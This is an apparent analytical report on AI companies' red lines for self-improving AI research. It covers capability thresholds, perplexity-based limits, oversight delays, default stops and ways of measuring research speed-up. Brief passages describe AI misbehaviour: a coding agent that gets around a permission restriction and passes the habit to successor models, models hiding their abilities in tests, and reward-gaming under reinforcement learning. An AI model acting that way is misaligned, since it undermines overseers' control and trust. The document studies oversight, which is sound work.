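| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
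| Anthropic, automated research | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Security research, full logging of AI development, alignment assessments and externally reviewed risk reports |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of a model speeds up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Recommended security against theft of the model |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can fully replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at similar cost | Recommended security against theft of the model |

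OpenAI's High level is a capability bound that is hard to observe, because the company has to judge how much help its researchers are getting and compare that with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level combines a capability bound with a pace bound. OpenAI gives the step from its model o1 to its model o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as the shortened time, which implies that such a step took about twenty weeks in 2024. Development stops at the Critical level, which is the clearest action named for any level in the table.

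Anthropic's line is much lower, at a doubling of pace, so it should give more warning, but it triggers milder actions. At that point Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, take on ambitious security projects, examine its models' behaviour systematically and publish the results for outside review. It recommends more than this for the industry as a whole, including a strong argument that even a malicious insider, including the chief executive, could not use the models to help cause a catastrophe. It declines to promise this alone, since less careful developers might not follow. Comparing only the factors of two and five is therefore misleading, because Anthropic's line, which it said in November 2026 it had met, leads to closer monitoring, whereas OpenAI's leads to a halt.

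Anthropic's first wording was also ambiguous. The company acknowledged that "two years of progress in one" could mean a doubling in the growth of AI capabilities or a doubling in the productivity of researchers. Suppose that, with computing held fixed, progress grows with the square root of the amount of research done. Doubling everyone's productivity would then speed up progress by only about 41 per cent, so the company would meet the threshold for productivity but fall well short of the one for capabilities. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1 and called the change minor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anyone who wants to hold the company to its threshold therefore has to check which text was in force, although Anthropic does publish a log of its changes. Stelling and colleagues consider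 such logs, with reasons for the changes, necessary for telling honest adaptation from a weakened commitment.

Google DeepMind's acceleration level is the hardest to observe, because "substantially" could mean almost any number. Its automation level is more concrete, since an evaluator could in principle give a team's work to a model and compare the results and costs. The company also sets useful alert thresholds on its tests, below the level itself, which are meant to flag a model before it gets there.

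### How late is OpenAI's red line?

The most detailed critique of any of these texts is *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, published online in 2026. Its main objection is that the Critical level comes too late. If "several months" means six, and progress jumps from its 2024 pace to five times that pace, OpenAI would make two and a half years' worth of progress before the pace condition was met, which the critic rounds up to three. Assuming a jump is charitable to OpenAI, because if the pace had instead climbed steadily from one to five times the 2024 pace over a year, that year would add another three years' worth.

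The other condition, a superhuman research-scientist agent, should in theory be met earlier, and OpenAI calls it the leading indicator. The critic dismisses it because by the time it is met, a model already does AI research better than the best people. OpenAI also gives no benchmark for when a model has reached that level.

A strict pace condition has some merit. Two releases in quick succession might reflect scheduling more than real acceleration, and a company that halted after every false alarm would soon stop taking them seriously. OpenAI's High level comes first, but it leads only to stronger security, which protects a model from theft and does little to limit the speed of the research.

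The critic also concludes that even a fivefold acceleration might be within measurement error, because estimates of the current rate are so uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that better methods halve the computing needed for a given pretraining result every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95 per cent range). The conclusion probably goes too far, but the uncertainty is a bigger problem for Anthropic's lower line. If an evaluator knew both the old and new rates only that roughly, with unrelated errors, a measured doubling could be anything from a slight slowdown to a speed-up of about four and a half times. A measured fivefold speed-up would almost certainly be at least a doubling. A lower line gives more warning, but it is harder to tell when a company has crossed it.

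Who decides whether a bound is safe also matters. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, its published account of the model's risks, reports that outside groups tested for biological and cyber dangers and for whether the model hides its abilities. According to the critique, no outside group tested for self-improvement. OpenAI may also lower its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. It would first have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge for itself that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

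The critic instead proposes a halt when METR's time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A good researcher needs roughly two months to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. With the horizon doubling about every three and a half months, the critic hoped for around two years to prepare. This bound is much more concrete, and it includes a halt. It would still be hard to apply, because the evaluator would need a stock of tasks that take people about two months and would have to know how long people took. A model could also finish long engineering tasks while remaining poor at choosing what to research, as several of the experiments with research agents suggest.

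### Concrete or meaningful

Some researchers think this difficulty affects every red line. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from universities and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper defines a red line as a limit that, if crossed, should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided on whether red lines were a good way to address it.

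A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit explained the central problem: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for. "No autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger well, but people could argue indefinitely about whether a system is doing it. A score limit on a named benchmark settles the argument, but a harmless model might exceed the limit and a dangerous one might stay below it.

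The interviewees also had practical worries. A researcher at a frontier company thought that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", and others thought enforcement might require unjustifiable surveillance. A former employee of one of the companies worried that a line could be drawn too early, handicapping useful work, or too late to help when people need it. Another company researcher expected any threshold fixed now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might pass it without much happening.

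Many of the sceptics preferred transparency. Five of the 25 interviewees said so clearly, often without being asked, and almost all 25 favoured measures such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. We can infer little about the profession at large from these numbers, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and finished the interviews before most of the events of 2026. But the forecaster's argument doesn't depend on the sample, and an unusually concrete proposal has since tested it.

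### The proposal for a shared limit

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want developers to agree on how capable superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman want a limit even if AI turns out to be perfectly aligned because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

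Altman and Brockman would tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They do offer perplexity as a way to measure how close a model is to that limit, and describe it as their "closest approximation of model IQ".

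Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. If a passage has *n* tokens, and the model gave the ones that actually appeared the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp[ −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n* ]

The quantity in square brackets is the log-perplexity. It equals the loss engineers track during training, and lower is better.

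Suppose a passage has four tokens, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The product, 0.01, is the probability that the model gives the whole passage. The perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.16, and the loss is about 1.15. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among a little over three equally likely tokens. A better model gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.625, 0.5 and 0.25. The product is one sixteenth, the perplexity is exactly 2 and the loss is about 0.69.

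OpenAI's real figures fall in this range. Pachocki (2026) published them on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued for using them as a shared standard. OpenAI computes them on internal code that it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The gaps compound with every token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about ten billion times higher than a model with a loss of 0.99 does.

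Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, about the level of the better model in the example, but admits not knowing what they will be. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would commit to staying behind a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Pachocki's example is a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

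Loss is easy to observe, at least inside a company, because engineers compute it anyway and it is a single number. It may also give earlier warning than most tests, since a developer can read it before post-training begins. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that it has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called it a natural metric for setting limits. Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. People can use the loss to tell that new abilities are likely, but they would still have to work out which safeguards are needed.

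### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit.

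One problem with limiting loss is that it misses much of what makes models capable. Loss measures the raw predictor that pretraining produces and does not reflect reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards outputs that score well. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, near 0.904, and o3's was roughly the same, but on the capability index in Kaplan's post they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. Mowshowitz also finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would therefore have let through most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

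Kaplan also expects that if a limit on loss stops companies from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes the warning in Kaplan's post that this "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns by scoring highly can learn to satisfy the scorer in ways nobody intended, so the limit could push developers towards a method whose results are harder to trust. Developers could also look for better ways to train while the limit was in force, then advance quickly once it was lifted.

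Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on loss, using data from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the same would hold, particularly because companies under a cap would have a stronger reason to improve everything else. Halving the pace would still be a large effect, but AI would keep becoming more capable under a cap on loss alone, and Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on how capable it becomes.

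The measure is also easy to manipulate. Each company tests its models on its own private code, and even an honest company's figures depend on how it divides text into tokens. In the example above, the better model gave a four-token passage a probability of one sixteenth. If another company's software split the same passage into five tokens, and its model gave the whole passage the same probability, the loss per token would fall from 0.69 to 0.55 even though both models predicted the text equally well. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a direct comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

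Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, but developers would still have an incentive to introduce others. A developer near the limit wants its model to look worse than it is, and can achieve this by testing on material that is harder to predict. An outsider without access to the test could not detect this. Kaplan's suggestion of evaluators who work inside the companies therefore seems to matter more than the choice of formula. Neither Pachocki nor Altman and Brockman included outside checks.

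### What defenders of thresholds answer

A crude measure can still support a good rule. Blood alcohol is a poor guide to how badly any one person drives, but police can measure it at the roadside, and drivers know in advance what will happen if they exceed the legal limit. One of the interviewees, a former researcher at a frontier company, similarly described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The critic of OpenAI's red line concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary but defends it because it commits the company in advance. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit limit lets outsiders see when a company has weakened it.

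The comparison with drink-driving is imperfect because a driver cannot get drunk in a way the breathalyser misses, whereas an AI developer can make gains that a perplexity limit misses by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The usual answer is to combine measures, so that one detects gains another misses. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and a regime that also used a capability index would have caught the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Mowshowitz thinks loss figures are useful even before companies can compare them, since what matters most at first is how loss changes between a single company's successive models.

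Defenders of fixed thresholds can propose several instead of one to answer the objection that any fixed threshold will come too early or too late. Anthropic's policy says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards. A misplaced threshold also matters less when the response is modest. If AI passes an early threshold and nothing much happens, the company has lost some time on extra logging and has learned something about its measurements.

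Transparency, the alternative sceptics prefer, is easier to agree on, but it leaves open what anyone should do with the information. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. OpenAI publishes similar figures. Bodkin and colleagues found that neither company had proposed a level at which such figures would trigger limits. A published rise in Claude's share to 60 per cent would therefore not oblige anyone to act.

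## How delay uses up a safety margin

If a company promised to act once AI led 60 per cent of its research, it would act some time after the share reached 60 per cent, because someone would first have to compile the figure, work out what it meant and choose a response. The models would keep improving in the meantime, so a warning threshold has to be far enough below the safe bound to allow for this delay.

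### The control loop

Engineers describe machine control as a loop. A sensor takes a reading, a controller compares it with the desired value and adjusts the machine, and the sensor takes another reading. The people who govern an AI developer follow a similar loop of measuring, interpreting, deciding and acting. In the worked example, the company measures by testing its agents and logging how much of the research they do. Its staff interpret the results by asking whether a better score reflects a real gain in ability. Someone with authority then decides on a response, and engineers act on it, perhaps by halting a training run.

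Each stage takes time, and a slow loop can fail even when everyone in it is right. *When Governance Falls Behind* (Lingenfelter, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that reads the temperature once a week, which is too slow to regulate a furnace. It also contrasts AI with Challenger, the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 after managers overrode engineers' warnings about its seals. The seals stayed the same while NASA argued about them, but AI models change while people discuss the test results, so a correct warning may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

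Measuring can take much longer than a reporting schedule suggests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August, mentions a gap in an automatic safety filter that the company did not notice for eleven months. Outsiders face a further delay because developers use their strongest models internally first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace of progress had barely changed, but that the scores of its internal models rule this out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

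Interpreting evidence is also slow. METR spent eleven weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR's earlier review (2026) of Anthropic's February risk report came out on 8 May, more than two months after the report, and showed mainly that the company needed better measurements. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the risk.

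Companies may lengthen the last two stages by trying to be careful. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that each added layer of procedure makes intervention slower and less coherent, because several bodies become responsible for overseeing the system but none has clear authority to stop it. The proposal is based on older research into organisations, and nobody has tested it on AI developers.

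### The arithmetic

Let *D* be the total delay in months, from the moment a model crosses the warning threshold until the response takes effect. Let *s* be the speed-up factor, the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. Then

progress before anyone acts = *s* × *D* months of progress at the old rate

The warning threshold must sit at least this far below the bound.

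Suppose a company reports every six months, reviews each report for a month and needs another month to act. In the worst case, a model crosses the threshold the day after the company closes the figures for one report, so six months pass before the next, and *D* is eight months. The average is five months, but a safety margin has to cover the worst case. Before anyone acts, the models make eight months of progress at the old pace, or sixteen at *s* = 2, roughly the factor in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

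If *s* is itself rising, multiplying is no longer enough, and the progress has to be added up month by month. Suppose *s* starts at 2 and doubles every year, so that after *t* months it equals 2 × 2^(*t*/12). Over eight months the total is

∫₀⁸ 2 × 2^(*t*/12) d*t* = (24 / ln 2) × (2^(8/12) − 1) ≈ 20 months

The table repeats the calculation for a shorter and a longer loop. All the figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

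| Total delay | *s* = 1 | *s* stays at 2 | *s* starts at 2 and doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (monthly reports) | 3 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 8 months (six-monthly reports) | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| 24 months (a quick new law) | 24 | 48 | 104 |

Nobody knows whether the speed-up will keep growing. Epoch AI compares several patterns that might describe past AI progress, including a constant rate, a single change of rate and exponential growth. The difference between a steady doubled pace and a rising one is tiny for a company that can respond within three months, but enormous for a legislature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

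Something like this delay has already occurred. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. At twice the old pace, AI would advance as much in those sixteen weeks as it used to in more than seven months.

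The formula also treats progress as smooth, but progress can jump when a new model is released. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares two Claude models released on 5 February and 7 April 2026. The later model was ahead by six to eight and a half months of progress at the earlier rate, depending on the estimation method. A model just under the warning threshold could have a successor well above it, so the margin should cover one such jump on top of *s* × *D*. This would raise the margin in the example from sixteen months to at least twenty-two.

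### Three ways to restore the margin

If the company had set its warning threshold below the bound by twelve months of progress at the old rate, an eight-month loop would leave four months to spare at that rate. At *s* = 2, the models would reach the bound after six months, on the day the report arrives and before anyone has read it.

The company could shorten the loop to six months, for example by reporting every four months. Starting with the longest stage makes sense because, at *s* = 2, switching from six-monthly to monthly reports saves ten months of old-rate progress, while cutting the review from a month to a week saves about a month and a half. But frequent reports are noisier, since one month's progress may be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

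Another option is to warn earlier by lowering the threshold to sixteen months below the bound. This requires no one to work faster, but the models may already have passed the new threshold. If they are only ten months from the bound at the old rate of progress, the warning will come too late.

The company could also slow the system until *s* is 1.5, which brings the progress made in eight months back to twelve months' worth. A mandatory wait between model generations, such as Anthropic's 14 days, works this way. Slowing down is the only one of these measures that also helps people whose delays the company cannot shorten, such as regulators. It also has the most serious drawbacks, since it postpones whatever good the models would do and lets rivals catch up.

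### Stopping by default

A default stop is a rule that halts work automatically when an alarm goes off or a required report fails to arrive, and keeps it halted until someone with authority finds that it can safely resume. Unlike a shorter loop, an earlier warning or a slower system, it stops the work before people interpret the alarm. Reviewers can take a week or a year without using up more of the margin, because the models they are studying have stopped improving.

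A default stop would help because diagnosis is difficult. Writing about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that an operator needs cognitive skill to diagnose a fault as a basis for shutting down. If operators must diagnose the fault first, the shutdown takes at least as long as the diagnosis. A default stop lets a person or software halt the process without knowing what is wrong.

Ginns and colleagues propose letting any of their monitoring systems freeze a research run on its own, so that a stop would happen at machine speed. Only a person on an outside review panel could lift the freeze, not a monitor or anyone at the company. A human would also have to approve each successor model, even if no alarm had gone off.

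A default stop cannot make up for slow measurement. If the company in the example still reports only every six months, its models make twelve months of progress at *s* = 2 before the report triggers the stop, which uses up a twelve-month margin. False alarms are also a problem, because the company would lose nearly a quarter of its research time if it had one a month and each took a week to clear. A default stop is therefore most practical when the alarm is fairly reliable and only the work that triggered the alarm has to stop.

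### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. By the time the harms were obvious, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

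Collingridge thought trying to predict the effects of a new technology was hopeless. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes do little harm, people discover them quickly, and finding and fixing them takes few resources. He considered a system easy to control if its controllers can respond to errors quickly and lose little in the meantime. In the terms used here, he wanted a small *D*.

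Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. When a goal is urgent, such as a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach may be more reasonable. Croy thinks most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, so people can predict their effects to some degree. This seems true of frontier AI. Developers can forecast a model's loss quite well but its new abilities rather badly, which is enough to justify a safety margin but not to set its exact size.

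Acceleration shortens the period in which people know enough to act and can still act easily. Suppose that period contains 24 months' worth of progress at the old rate, and a company's response loop takes eight months. At the old rate, the company has 16 months after its first response to see whether it worked and try again. At *s* = 2, the whole period lasts only 12 months, which leaves four months after the first response, too few for a second loop. Faster progress also brings evidence of harm sooner, but that helps only if people can respond faster too.

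Cars became hard to change because people built their lives around them. Self-improvement adds a new way for a technology to become hard to change, because an AI system can pass its behaviour on to its successors. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that gets around a permission restriction, saves the method as a reusable skill and scores well with it. A later model trained on that agent's work may inherit the habit, and may keep it even if the original skill is deleted. If this happened while people were still interpreting an alarm, stopping would prevent further changes, but the company would still have to trace and repair every system that had learned from the agent.

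### Bottlenecks, faster oversight and real danger

Progress may not keep accelerating. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that researchers also need computing for experiments, so AI has to speed up their labour much more than it speeds up progress. Good ideas also get harder to find, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled a stricter bottleneck. If half of a researcher's work is not coding, and AI cannot speed that half up, even instant coding can at most double the output.

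Bottlenecks like these would reduce the margin a company needs but not eliminate it. With an eight-month loop, the margin is sixteen months instead of twenty if *s* stays at 2, and eight if *s* falls back to 1. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders cannot check it.

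AI could also speed up oversight. Suppose it made every stage of the eight-month loop ten times faster except the final month of acting. *D* would fall to 1.7 months, and at *s* = 2 the company would need a margin of about three and a half months, less than half of what it needed before AI sped anything up. But bottlenecks limit oversight too. However fast the AI becomes, *D* cannot fall below the month that people need to act, so the required margin would start growing again as *s* rose. The company would also be relying on AI systems to judge whether AI systems were safe.

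The most serious objection is that a capability index does not measure danger. METR thought that Anthropic's July models might have crossed the early warning threshold, but it agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the point more generally. It compares the usual interval between important changes to a deployed system with the time needed to assess and respond to them. If the response takes longer than the interval, safeguards will not necessarily fail, because existing restrictions may already cover the change, and a developer can postpone deployment until it is ready. So a company that overruns its margin has lost its assurance of safety, but a catastrophe does not necessarily follow.

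The index can also miss a danger. If the company gives an existing agent access to the code that trains the next model, the agent's score stays the same and *s* × *D* shows no progress, but the agent could now do serious damage in minutes. No warning threshold on capability would catch this, however low the company set it. The company would need a bound on the agent's actions and a way to enforce it faster than the agent can act.

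## Measuring how fast AI research is speeding up

The size of a safety margin depends on the speed-up factor, which no single measurement gives. A developer or outside evaluator has to estimate it from several imperfect indicators, ideally on a regularly updated dashboard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) comes close to such a dashboard. It groups its indicators into inputs (such as how much staff use agents, and what that costs compared with human labour), process (research activity and what researchers think of the help) and outputs (code, experiments and a capability index). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has a shorter list: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates its computing.

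### Spending, staff and code

Data on computing and headcount are useful mainly for ruling out other explanations for faster progress. A company that doubles its chips or research staff may improve its models faster even if AI does none of the research, so an evaluator has to know how much both have grown before crediting AI with any of the speedup.

Spending on agents shows how widely researchers have adopted them, but not how much the agents achieve. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day.

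The share of code that AI writes is the figure companies quote most often, but it is easy to misread. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day may still write 100 while an agent adds 900. AI then writes 90 per cent of the code, but the engineer is ten times as productive only if the agent's lines are worth as much as the engineer's own. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that a 90 per cent share would mean a boost of less than twofold, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

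Code volume can also overstate productivity gains. Engineers at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates how much more productive they became. Kwa (2026) still infers from the figure, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher there gets done, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

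A simple version of this kind of calculation shows where they might differ. Suppose research output grows with the square root of the amount of useful code, all else being equal. Eight times as much useful code then gives about 2.8 times the research. If an eightfold increase in code is only a threefold increase in useful code, the figure drops to about 1.7. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and the size of the result depends heavily on that assumption.

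### Tasks that agents finish alone

Counting finished tasks measures research more directly than counting lines of code. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of the time at writing code for inference, which means running a finished model for users.

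However, a success rate doesn't directly measure speed-up. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand. If the researcher hands it to an agent, writing the instructions and checking the result takes half an hour, and if the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task from scratch. At a success rate of *p*, the researcher spends an average of 0.5 + 3 × (1 − *p*) hours per task.

| Tasks | Success rate | Average hours per task | Speed-up on these tasks |
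|---|---|---|---|
| All, March | 23% | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| All, October | 46% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Monitoring training runs, October | 79% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Code for inference, October | 25% | 2.75 | 1.1 |

The success rates are OpenAI's, and the other numbers are illustrative. On these assumptions, agents were barely worth using in March but cut task time by about 30 per cent in October. They would waste time if their success rate were below one in six. Checking time matters just as much. If checking took an hour and a half instead of half an hour, agents would still have slowed researchers down in October.

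Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. The success rate will understate progress if researchers assign harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to assign only what agents do well. A fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem, but it would eventually stop being informative because agents would solve nearly all of them.

### Asking the staff

Surveys of researchers are an unreliable way to fill the gap, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers did some tasks with AI and others without. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

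AI tools have improved a lot since then, and METR thinks it likely that developers were faster with them by early 2026. But when METR tried to repeat the experiment, it cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. It also could not reliably time the work of developers who ran several agents at once. METR therefore describes its newer data as only very weak evidence for the size of the speedup. The old result is a poor guide to how much AI speeds developers up now, but it is still a good reason to distrust their own estimates of the speedup.

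Anthropic has relied on such estimates. In one of its system cards, heavy users of Claude estimated their own speed-up at a median of 2x and a mean above 3x, which suggests that a few people gave very high answers. Hjalmar Wijk of METR, quoted in *wunan's shortform*, suspected that the numbers were inflated. He added that, taken at face value, they would mean even the most aggressive forecasts had underestimated progress.

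METR's most detailed criticism of a staff survey came in May 2026, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had used the survey to help argue that there was very little risk of its models automating research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which can matter in a small survey. METR also thought that Anthropic's overall argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could fully automate it.

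METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. It recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers.

A better questionnaire would still have to define the quantity being measured. Suppose the researcher in the worked example used to try three learning-rate schedules a week, and an agent now tries thirty. The researcher could honestly report a tenfold gain, but if the extra twenty-seven were the least promising ideas on the list, the company may have gained very little. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to say precisely which quantity it means and how large its leaders believe it is. It also suggests that a third party should survey or interview the staff, which would help with framing and pressure from managers but not with the honest misjudgement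 that METR's trial found.

### Capability indices

A capability index avoids asking how people work and measures the models they produce. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, in much the way that examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. The usual approach gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

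where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. A model from 2024 and one from 2026 can appear on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link them.

The formula also shows why easy benchmarks stop being useful. With *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and one more unit of ability raises the score to 73. A model three units above the difficulty scores 95 per cent, and another unit raises that only to 98. At 98 per cent, an error of one percentage point in the score distorts the estimate of ability about fourteen times as much as it would at 50 per cent.

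To get a speed-up factor, an evaluator plots each model's ability against its date, measures the slope in an earlier and a later period, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If an index rose 15 points a year and now rises 28.5, the factor is 1.9. The factor depends as much on the baseline as on the recent data. If the earlier rate was really 20 points a year, the same recent progress gives a factor of only 1.4.

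A faster rise in AI capabilities does not show what caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Researchers at the time were still mostly pasting in snippets from chatbots, so the acceleration most likely came from people finding a better method.

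Industry totals can also mislead because their growth can speed up simply as faster-growing companies become a larger share. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. A dashboard should therefore show each developer separately.

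### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the pace of AI research inside one company is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to assess it while preparing to go public. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

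METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own list, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

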